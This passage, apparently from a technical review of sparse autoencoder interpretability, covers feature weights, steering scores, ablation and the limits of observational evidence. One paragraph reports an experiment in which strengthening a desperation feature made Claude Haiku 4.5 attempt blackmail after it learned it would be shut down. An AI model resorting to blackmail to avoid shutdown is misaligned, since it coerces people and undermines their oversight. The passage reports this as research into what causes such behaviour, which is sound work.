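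An analyst with a stored set could estimate this mean by running the model once on each passage. The formula squares the activation, so strong activations count for more than in an ordinary average. In the earlier invented distribution, where 1% of active tokens have activation 10, those tokens supply 7% of the total activation but 30% of the total squared activation. The top examples should therefore represent effectiveness better than the mean effect when active, if pₜ is similar at strong and weak activations. An analyst who can't run the model can still check whether the top-scoring tokens ever follow the peaks, although twenty passages will show only the most common continuations.

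### Weights between features

When a feature's token list is uninformative, it may help to see which later features it influences. Let eⱼ be the encoder direction of feature j in a later layer's autoencoder, meaning the learned weights that determine when j fires. The direct weight from feature i to feature j is

Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ

Each unit of feature i's activation adds Vᵢⱼ to the number the encoder computes for feature j before setting negative results to zero. If feature i's activation is 5 and Vᵢⱼ is 0.2, feature i adds 1. Whether j fires depends on the rest of the vector. If it does, the analyst can read j's logit lens scores, which tend to be more informative because j is closer to the output.

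However, many large weights between features have no function. If an autoencoder has 65,536 features in a 2,304-coordinate space, their directions can't all be perpendicular. If the directions were random unit vectors, a typical dot product would be about 0.02 in size, and the largest of 65,536 would be about 0.09. Trained features aren't random, but there are still too many for all of them to be perpendicular, so some unrelated features overlap. A large weight between two features that are never active together can't pass activation from one to the other. Researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights.

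Turner and colleagues found that, among their model's direct weights from input tokens to output tokens, the largest weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model can, however, complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all the weights they studied raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. Removing weights by raw size instead raised the loss more at every level of removal.

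Two measures correct for this by taking into account how often features are active together. Turner and colleagues credit expected residual attribution, or ERA, to earlier work on transcoders, and describe target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, as a variant that Anthropic introduced:

ERAᵢⱼ = E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)] × Vᵢⱼ

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × Vᵢⱼ

E is the average over all tokens in a corpus, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 where feature j is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is feature i's average direct contribution to j over the tokens where j is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where j is strongly active, because weak activations often mix unrelated meanings. It also divides by j's mean activation.

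Suppose a source feature has activation 5 on 20 tokens of a 10,000-token corpus and zero elsewhere. It has direct weights to three later features:

| Later feature | Direct weight | Where it fires | Tokens shared with the source | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 tokens, activation 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 30 tokens, activation 4 | 15 | 0.0015 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 5,000 tokens, activation 1 | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

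Feature A ranks first by raw weight, although it never fires with the source. ERA eliminates A but doesn't distinguish B from C. Feature C fires on 10 of the 20 tokens where the source fires, but this overlap is expected by chance because C fires on half the corpus. TWERA ranks B far ahead of both A and C.

Neither measure handles inhibition well. If the source always switches a later feature off, the two are never active together and both measures are zero, however important the connection. A pair with a tiny direct weight can also have a high TWERA if the two features are often active together. Even so, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that lists of later features ranked by TWERA modestly improved a language model's predictions of which features would steer behaviour.

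### Estimating coactivation from stored passages

ERA and TWERA cannot be computed from the weights alone, because their averages come from running the model on broad data. They also take a lot of storage. With 64 active features in each of two layers, every token produces 4,096 active pairs, and a scan as long as the one behind the Gemma-2-2B page would produce about 19 billion. The studies described here do not test whether a stored set of examples could substitute for the broad data, so the rest of this subsection is reasoning from the formulas.

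Checking whether two features share stored passages is an almost useless test of whether they fire together. Suppose each fires on 10,000 tokens and they share 5,000 of them. The later feature should be active at about 10 of the source feature's 20 stored peaks. If the strengths of the two features are unrelated, each of those 10 tokens has only a 0.2% chance of being among the later feature's own top 20. The expected number of shared peaks is therefore 0.02, so the stored sets would nearly always have no peaks in common, even though the features fire together on half of their tokens.

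A better approach is to run the model on the source feature's passages and record which later features fire. Tokens where the source is inactive add nothing to E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)] or E[aᵢaⱼ], so a random sample of the source's active tokens is enough to estimate both up to a common factor, the source's firing rate. That factor doesn't affect the ranking of later features by ERA.

TWERA also requires E[aⱼ], the later feature's mean activation over the whole corpus. This is only one number per feature, but the analyst can't get it from the stored passages. If the analyst estimated it from the 20 source-active tokens in the example, the ratio E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] would be 5 for both B and C. Their TWERA values would become 1.0 and 1.5, and C would rank first even though it shares tokens with the source only by chance.

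A real stored set also misses most weak activations, such as those of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on other San Francisco landmarks. On that text, the feature may often fire together with later features for those landmarks. The top examples would miss most of these pairings and make later features specific to the bridge look more important than they are. Keeping some randomly chosen active tokens would reduce this bias, as it does for mean effects. An analyst who can run the passages can also ablate the feature on them, so coactivation is mainly useful for finding how an effect reaches the output.

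### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues propose two scores for deciding whether a feature's logit lens tokens describe what activates it or what it makes the model write. Both start from the 20 tokens with the highest logit lens scores.

To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues note the token on which the feature was most active in each of 20 to 100 stored Neuronpedia passages. The score is the fraction of these peak tokens that appear among the feature's 20 logit lens tokens. It requires no new run of the model.

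The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. From the 20 logit lens tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. In Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, a token ranked third with a probability of 0.2 has a P of almost exactly 0.2, so for likely tokens the score nearly equals the probability. The logit lens tokens usually have almost no probability after a neutral prompt, so one run with the intervention is enough, and it took about six seconds per feature. Because the intervention is so strong, the score indicates what steering can do but may be a poor guide to the effect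 of removing the feature at its natural strength.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A layer-22 feature with "hair" among its top tokens has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A few features score high on both, such as one whose top token is "contact", but steering with that feature made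 the model output "lenses".

The near-zero output scores in early layers can be consistent with Liu and Deng's ablations, where removing a layer-5 feature typically changed its top token's logit by 1.36. A change of that size shifts a token's odds by a factor of only about four, so a very unlikely token stays very unlikely. Liu and Deng also tested only features with coherent token lists, on passages that strongly activate those features.

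To test whether the output score helps choose features for steering, Arad and colleagues steered the models on 50 short prompts and counted how many of each feature's 20 logit lens tokens appeared in the generated texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Choosing features only from the later layers, which requires no intervention, raised the average to about 0.8. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

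Their second test avoids this problem. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, uses a language model to judge whether the text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
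| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result, but filtering raised the score of their own unfiltered run by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the threshold, while the published scores for the other methods include them, so the comparison with ReFT-r1 is between scores on different sets of concepts.

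Someone who has the weights and a stored set but can't run the model can use only the input score. A high input score suggests that the feature's top tokens mainly describe what activates it, so one shouldn't expect amplifying the feature to make the model write them. A low input score doesn't show that the feature promotes those tokens, since many middle-layer features have low input and output scores. It is a better sign of promotion for features in the last third of the model, where high output scores are most common.

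## What the text of the examples alone can predict

Someone who has only the stored passages usually guesses that a feature that fires on a topic also makes the model write about that topic. This is a reasonable starting point because text about volcanoes tends to stay on that subject, so a model predicts it better if a mention of volcanoes raises the probability of related words.

A guess about a feature's downstream effect based on its top-activating examples can be wrong because the examples show only what activates the feature. The effect depends on the feature's decoder direction and the remaining layers, which the examples don't show.

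In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it, however, makes the model write about war. The connection makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a reader who saw only the business sentences would probably have predicted more business vocabulary.

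A feature can also detect a word without promoting it, as many early-layer features do. It could lower that word's probability of coming next, which would be useful where the word is unlikely to appear twice in a row.

The text after each peak is one clue about the output. Those words can't have caused the activation, because they come later. If "war" follows the peak in 12 of 20 passages, the feature is active where "war" is a good prediction, and it may help the model predict it. But the word comes from the corpus, and the model might have predicted it equally well without the feature. For example, "Bridge" is very likely after "Golden Gate" whatever any single feature contributes. It would be useful to compare these passages with similarly worded ones where the feature is inactive, but a set of top-activating examples leaves those out.

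### Similar passages, different effects

Goel and colleagues tested how well top-activating examples distinguish features that affect an answer from similar features that don't. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs in its own layer and later ones.

The first prompt asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the features active on this prompt looked almost the same. Both had top examples about the colour green in computer code and logit lens lists full of words for green, and both fired on the same token, in similar middle layers. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

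The researchers used TWERA to rank the later-layer features that each one influences, and the rankings suggested an explanation. The feature with no effect was connected to features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. The other was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". If so, the hex feature should matter for a question about hex codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

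The result was similar for a question about the colour of a sapphire, where three features all seemed to be about blue. From the features' examples and connections, the researchers concluded that one was about colour in general, another was about red, green and blue as a group, and the third was about naming the colour blue. Only inhibiting the third changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

To see whether this held more widely, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The researchers repeated the ranking with the features reordered so that the correct one appeared in every position twice.

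The score is the normalized rank of the correct feature:

normalized rank = (predicted rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means the model always ranked the correct feature first, and random ordering would give 0.5 on average. The last column below gives each score as an average place in a group of four.

| Information given for each feature | Normalized rank | Equivalent place among four |
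|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Top examples and logit lens tokens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With only the top examples, the model did little better than chance. Adding the logit lens tokens barely helped, while adding the later features helped more. Even with all three kinds of information, the correct feature typically ranked second.

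Ten groups are too few to measure these differences well. The normalized rank in a random ranking of four features has a standard deviation of 0.37. If the model's preferences within a group stay much the same when the order changes, the average over ten groups has a standard error of about 0.12, so even the best score is 1.2 standard errors better than chance. Comparisons between rows are somewhat more reliable because every row uses the same groups, but Goel and colleagues report only the averages. They also ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

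The researchers deliberately grouped features with similar examples, so a reader could hardly have told them apart from the examples alone. The result doesn't show how often a reader would misjudge a feature picked at random. It also depends on how well Opus 4.7 reads the examples, and a person or a stronger model might notice distinctions it missed.

Features with similar top examples can also differ in whether they cause dangerous behaviour. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The feature that caused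 blackmail had similar top examples and logit lens tokens to one that didn't. However, it connected to later features about acting out of desperation, while the others connected to later features about discussing it.

### How well descriptions predict steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a much larger test, on randomly sampled features. They compared three kinds of short feature description, based on the feature's activating examples, its logit lens tokens, or the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts. They took most of the example-based descriptions from public collections such as Neuronpedia, and GPT-4o mini wrote all the other descriptions.

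Each description then faced two tests.

- **Input test.** Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation.
- **Output test.** The researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", which gave twelve short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini read the description and picked the set of texts that matched it best. A random choice would be right one time in three.

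These are the percentages of descriptions that passed:

| Features | Test | Activating examples | Logit lens tokens | Tokens changed by amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, main vector | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | Input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| | Output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, main vector | Input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
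| | Output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, MLP neurons | Input | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 |
| | Output | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

The last group consists of individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. The margins of error are about two to three percentage points.

Descriptions based on activating examples did best on every input test. On the output test, descriptions based on amplification and on the logit lens did better by 2 to 9 points in three of the four groups. In the fourth, the Llama-3.1-8B autoencoder, the example-based descriptions did about as well as those based on amplification and clearly better than those based on the logit lens.

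These results are more encouraging than the ranking test for someone reading the passages, but only for some features. If the judge recognised some descriptions and guessed at random on the rest, a pass rate of 49.2% would mean that it recognised 24% of all descriptions, and a rate of 71.8% would mean 58%. For the features of Gemma's MLP outputs, the figure would be only 3%, within the margin of error of zero. So examples can reveal a fair amount or almost nothing about what a feature makes a model write, depending on the model and where in it the feature lies.

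A description that better captures what activates a feature may not better capture its effect. For the Llama neurons, the researchers also tested a more elaborate method, which generates several candidate descriptions from the activating examples and keeps the one that best predicts activations. These descriptions passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary descriptions. Their pass rate on the output test was only slightly higher, at 39.0% compared with 36.9%, a difference about as large as the margin of error.

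Examples also added little to descriptions that already drew on output tokens. Adding them to the other two kinds of material changed the output score by −2.5 to +3.8 points across the four groups.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read and compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma features, one based on examples and one based on logit lens tokens. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the logit lens description was a more general version of the example-based one, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the business and war feature. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. For instance, the examples for one feature mentioned notable places, organisations and events, while its output tokens concerned self-reflection and purpose.

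The 41% is probably too high for features in general, because the researchers included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests. This removed many of the cases in which the examples predicted the output poorly.

Like intervention scoring, the output test fixes the KL divergence of the edits, which removes differences in the size of the effect. It also doesn't distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses, so a description can pass by naming the right subject without specifying whether the feature makes the model mention it more or less.

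Some features have no stored examples because nothing in the scanned corpus activated them. In some Gemma-2 autoencoders, this group made up as much as 29% of features. The researchers sampled 1,850 of these features and wrote prompts based on their output tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features on the model's main vector and 9.1% of those on MLP outputs. A lack of examples is therefore poor evidence that no text would activate a feature, and even weaker evidence that amplifying it would have no effect.

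### Whether readable features steer better

A reader may feel more confident about a feature's effect when the text of its top examples is clear. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on whole autoencoders in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

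The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from its examples, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. They measured usefulness by steering with 100 features from each autoencoder and scoring the resulting text from 0 to 2 with AxBench. The intended concept for each feature is a description of what activates it, so steering succeeds only if the feature also promotes that concept.

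The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. This correlation is the share of autoencoder pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means that the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders. The correlation was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token and 0.18 with 160 or 320. With 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

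Each of these comparisons uses averages for two autoencoders. A design that produces clearer features may also produce features that steer better, even if the clearest features within a single autoencoder steer no better than the others. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about whether a clear set of examples makes an individual feature's effect easier to predict.

The study's preprint, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), reports average steering scores between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three models before feature selection. Amplifying a feature thus seldom produced fluent, relevant text about what activates it. A low score does not always mean that the feature promotes something else, because low fluency or a failure to follow the instruction can also lower the score.

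The researchers next selected features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the selected features raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because they tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the subset that steered best. Even so, measuring the output directly helped identify useful features, regardless of what their examples looked like.

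In the preprint, interpretability also had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the gain from this selection. However, the gain is a percentage of the starting score. An autoencoder that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% but ends with the higher score. A near-zero correlation with percentage gains is therefore compatible with a positive correlation with the final scores, so interpretability may still matter once one has chosen effective features.

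### Many explanations fit the same observations

Guo and colleagues prove a more general limit on what observation can establish. Even if an analyst has the model's activation vectors and outputs for a set of texts, which is more than a stored set usually contains, many rules for how the output responds to the activations may fit those observations. These rules can predict different effects from editing a feature.

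Their simplest example has two coordinates that are always equal. The observed vectors might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. In fact, the output copies the second coordinate. An analyst who fits a line to the first coordinate finds a perfect relationship with slope 1 and predicts that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1. The true effect is zero. Other rules fit the same observations just as well:

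| Rule for the output | Effect of raising the first coordinate by 1 |
|---|---|
| Second coordinate | 0 |
| First coordinate | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 |
| Three times the first minus twice the second | 3 |

More observations of the same kind would not help, because all the rules in the table give the same output whenever the coordinates are equal. Editing one coordinate creates a case the data never included. Features that always fire together pose the same problem for someone reading passages. If one feature fires on the topic of density and another on physics textbooks, and all the passages come from physics textbooks about density, a reader can't tell from the text which feature raises the probability of the word "density".

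The general argument works in the same way. Take the differences between the observed activation vectors, and let v be a direction perpendicular to all of them. If F is the true response and x₁ is one of the observed vectors, then

F′(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F for every observed vector, whatever the value of t. But moving the activation by one unit along v (if v has length one) changes F′ by t more than it changes F. Since t can be any number, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This applies to the gradient estimate and to the measured effect of an edit alike.

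The result holds under three conditions. The evidence must consist only of activations and outputs, or of statistics calculated from them, such as correlations. The average edit must not be an exact combination of the differences between observed vectors. And the analyst must have no prior reason to exclude rules with the extra linear term. Assuming that the response has little curvature doesn't exclude them, because a linear term adds no curvature. A limit on how steep the response can be would narrow the range of possible effects, but usually not to a single value.

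Small sets of text nearly always meet the condition on the edit. The differences between twenty peak vectors cover at most 19 independent directions, while Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 coordinates, so a decoder direction will almost never be an exact combination of those differences. Guo and colleagues had at most eleven prompts in each group they analysed, and nearly all of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions their data covered. With enough varied text to cover every direction, this argument would no longer apply, but nonlinear rules that match at the observed points could still differ between them.

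The usual reply is that an analyst with the weights does not have to choose among hypothetical rules, because a single backward pass gives the slope of the model's actual response in every direction at a given prompt. Guo and colleagues make this point themselves, and their gradient estimates nearly always had the right sign. Their result therefore limits methods that rely on observation alone, including any reading of stored passages, but not methods that use the weights or experiments.

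A reader's guess may still be right. Experience with other features can make some rules much more plausible than others. The pass rates of Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide such evidence, because they show how often descriptions based on examples matched the output of features that were amplified in experiments. But the support for the guess then comes from those experiments, and the stored passages only help the reader decide which of the tested features the new one resembles.

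### From passages to a shortlist

The evidence supports using passages to propose candidate features. A reader who wants to know which features affect a model's answers about colour can search the text for features that fire on colour words, and will probably find some that matter and others that don't. Passages can also suggest the likely direction of a feature's effect. If a feature fires on a topic and the words after its peaks belong to that topic, the more natural first guess is that the feature promotes the topic rather than suppresses it, though none of these studies measured how often readers guess the direction correctly.

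Passages are a much worse basis for estimating the size of a feature's effect, because they don't show how sensitive the model's output is to the feature. Even an analyst who has the model's outputs can get the size badly wrong. For the features that Guo and colleagues selected, the model's actual sensitivity was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope their linear probe gave.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, similarly found that a method can identify influential features without predicting the size of their effect well. They compared the features active when a model answers a question directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. Ablating the features common to both lowered the probability of the answer, while ablating the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap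 between the two sets barely predicted how much the probability fell. When the overlap was above its median, the effect was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A shortlist drawn from text can still save a lot of computation for someone who can run the model. Ablating 50 shortlisted features on twenty passages each takes 1,000 ablated runs, compared with about 1.3 million runs to ablate all the features in an autoencoder with 65,536. The shortlist may omit features like the one for business and war, whose effects are hard to predict from their examples. Adding some features chosen by gradient or by their output tokens reduces that risk, because those methods don't require the activating text to resemble the output.

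## When the effect depends on context, on other features or on the autoencoder

Ablating a feature on every stored passage gives exact effects for those passages, but their average can mislead. A feature may raise a word's probability in one passage and lower it in another, or other features may produce the same effect when it is ablated. Some large effects also come from how a particular autoencoder divides the model's activity into features. Adding more top-activating passages would not solve these problems, but further measurements on the stored passages can often detect them.

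### One feature, many directions of effect

Ablating a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction from h, but the logits can change in different directions from one passage to another because later layers process the edited vector together with the rest of the passage. For example, a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should raise the logit for "apple" in one passage and "car" in another.

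As an invented example, suppose that "apple" and "car" are the only two possible next words, and that the correct one's logit is 3 higher in each passage. Removing the feature lowers the correct word's logit by 2 and raises the other's by 2:

| | Change in "apple" logit | Change in "car" logit | Change in log-probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage where "apple" is correct | −2 | +2 | −1.26 |
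| Passage where "car" is correct | +2 | −2 | −1.26 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |

The average logit changes make the feature look inactive, but removing it makes the model choose the wrong word in both passages. The last column shows its influence because it measures the effect on whichever word is correct. A feature that always favours "apple" changes the logits in the same direction in both passages, but its effects on the correct word have opposite signs and can cancel.

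Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, study this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They remove one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in every logit at the token where the model gives its answer. Both runs use the autoencoder's reconstruction, so neither contains the error term. Dividing each list of changes by its length gives vectors v₁ to vₙ of length one, and the directional agreement is their average dot product over all pairs:

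agreement = (sum of vⱼ · vₖ over all j ≠ k) / (n(n − 1))

The score is 1 if all the effects point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. If S is the sum of the n vectors, the score also equals (|S|² − n) / (n(n − 1)), which is quicker to compute.

For the two passages above, the agreement is −1. But with ten passages of each kind, S is zero and the score is −20/380, or about −0.05, which is almost the same as for twenty unrelated effects. Hoang and colleagues therefore also test whether the effects lie on one axis with both signs, form separate clusters, or span only a few dimensions.

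They applied the method to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each. The first was a ReLU autoencoder, and the second was a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations. The third was a Matryoshka Batch TopK autoencoder, which sets that limit for a whole batch of tokens and learns nested sets of features.

The fact-like features came from a test of whether an edit can change the country that the model gives for a city. The copying-like features were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as repeating a word that had followed an earlier pattern, applying made-up rules or translating words. These are the results for the three autoencoders combined:

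| Shape of the effects | Fact-like features | Copying-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Low-dimensional | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| One axis with both signs, or separate clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No class fits | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

The fact-like column leaves out 8,750 features that had fewer than eight usable contexts. Its low-dimensional share was 14% for the ReLU autoencoder, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka. The copying-like column counts a feature once for each task that selected it.

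Fact-like features more often have effects confined to a few directions, but a single shared direction is rare in both groups. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, because the copying tasks deliberately vary the correct answer. The counts also depend on cutoffs that Hoang and colleagues describe as reporting choices, and more than half of the features fit no class. The table therefore shows how rarely effects met a strict test of consistency, but gives little information about how much the other effects varied.

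Features without a consistent direction can still have a large effect. Removing nine copying-like features together from the TopK autoencoder cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were about as active reduced it to 93.6% on average.

An analyst can compute the agreement from the ablations already run on the stored peaks, provided that the program saved all the logits. The analyst should first subtract each list's average change, to remove any shift shared by all the logits, and drop near-duplicate passages, because they raise the agreement. Low agreement among the top examples is good evidence that the effect depends on context, but high agreement is less conclusive, because the top examples may resemble one another more than they resemble the other text on which the feature fires.

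### Features that do the same job

Single ablations add up to the effect of a joint ablation only if the features act independently. Suppose that features A and B are active on the same token. The table gives the fall in the output measure M in three invented cases:

| | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either feature is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
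| Both features are needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The last column is

interaction = fall without both − fall without A − fall without B

When either feature is enough, ablating each one alone has no effect, so neither appears to matter. When both are needed, their separate effects add up to 4, twice the true joint effect. Averaging the effect of removing A before B and the effect of removing A after B gives A a credit of 1 in all three cases. This average is the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based.

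An analyst can look for redundancy by removing the feature together with each of the other features active at a stored peak. If 64 features are active, removing each of the 63 partners alone and then together with the feature takes 126 runs per passage, or 2,520 for twenty passages. This is practical for one feature, but it misses cases in which a third feature can also produce the same effect. Using gradients to choose a few likely partners would take less compute, but the gradient can be close to zero for features that can substitute for each other.

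Later layers can also compensate when a feature is removed, which researchers call **self-repair**. For example, a later attention head might add information about bridges only when earlier layers have not supplied it.

The final normalization alone can partly compensate for removing a feature. Suppose the feature contributes a vector of length 6 to the final vector, and the rest is perpendicular to it and has length 8, so the whole vector has length 10. If both parts raise the same token's logit in proportion to their length, and normalization divides by the total length, the logit is (6 + 8) / 10 = 1.4. Without the feature it is 8 / 8 = 1. The logit falls by only 0.4, although the feature supplied 0.6 of it, because dividing by the shorter length raises the remaining part's contribution from 0.8 to 1.

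None of the studies described here measures how much self-repair hides the effects of autoencoder features. One can measure this on a stored passage by comparing an ordinary ablation with one that holds the later layers' outputs and the final divisor at their original values. In the example, the fall is 0.4 in the first run and 0.6 in the second, so self-repair hides 0.2 of the effect.

This comparison cannot show whether a later layer began promoting the token as a backup when the feature was removed, or had been suppressing the token and then stopped. It is also of little use for a feature that acts mainly through later layers, because holding their outputs fixed removes most of the feature's effect. Ordinary ablation is still the right measure of the effect of removing the feature, but it can understate how much the feature contributed while it was present.

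### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder can divide one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for density, while a larger one has separate features for the density of materials, populations and traffic. Each narrower feature may have a large effect when active, but it fires less often, so its mean effect over all tokens is smaller. If two of them fire together, each may also produce only part of the effect.

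Absorption stops a general feature from activating on some examples of its concept. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for cities and another for Paris. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once, so the Paris feature's decoder direction may come to include the information that Paris is a city, and the city feature then doesn't activate on "Paris". Ablating the city feature there changes nothing, even if the language model uses the information that Paris is a city. Ablating the Paris feature removes the general city information along with the information specific to Paris.

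The stored examples of the city feature would mention London and Tokyo, and a reader could easily overlook the absence of Paris. An analyst can check for such gaps by replacing the city name in several stored passages and rerunning the model. If the feature switches off for one name, the analyst can look for another feature that switches on instead and check whether the two have similar decoder directions. Ablating both features on all versions of the passages then gives a better estimate of the concept's effect. Absorption may also be one reason some features fail to fire on generated text that closely resembles their real examples.

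### Whether an ablation carries over to another training run

An autoencoder trained again from a different random start learns a somewhat different set of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its counterpart from another training run. The tests used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li paired the features of two autoencoders so that their decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall, removed each member of a pair separately, and calculated

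error = (sum of |counterpart's effect − feature's effect|²) / (sum of |feature's effect|²)

The effects are changes in the model's output on the same images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference was at most half the size of the original effect. In three combinations of model, layer and autoencoder size, 12%, 41% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the counterparts or used a second autoencoder with random decoder directions.

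If one training run splits a feature that another keeps whole, a combination of features should succeed where a single counterpart fails. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features to each original feature. The number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. Splitting that a fixed weighted sum can reverse therefore explains few of the failures.

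In language models, combinations seem to matter more. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M several times and tried to rebuild each decoder direction from those of another run. A single direction was enough for only 20% of them. Both results can be right because the image test is stricter. Several directions may add up to the original direction even though their features fire on different tokens, and in that case removing them would not reproduce the original ablation.

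For someone with two autoencoders for the same layer, Li's image study offers a cheaper check that stops at the edited layer. If all decoder directions have length one, the difference between what the two features add to the model's vectors is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

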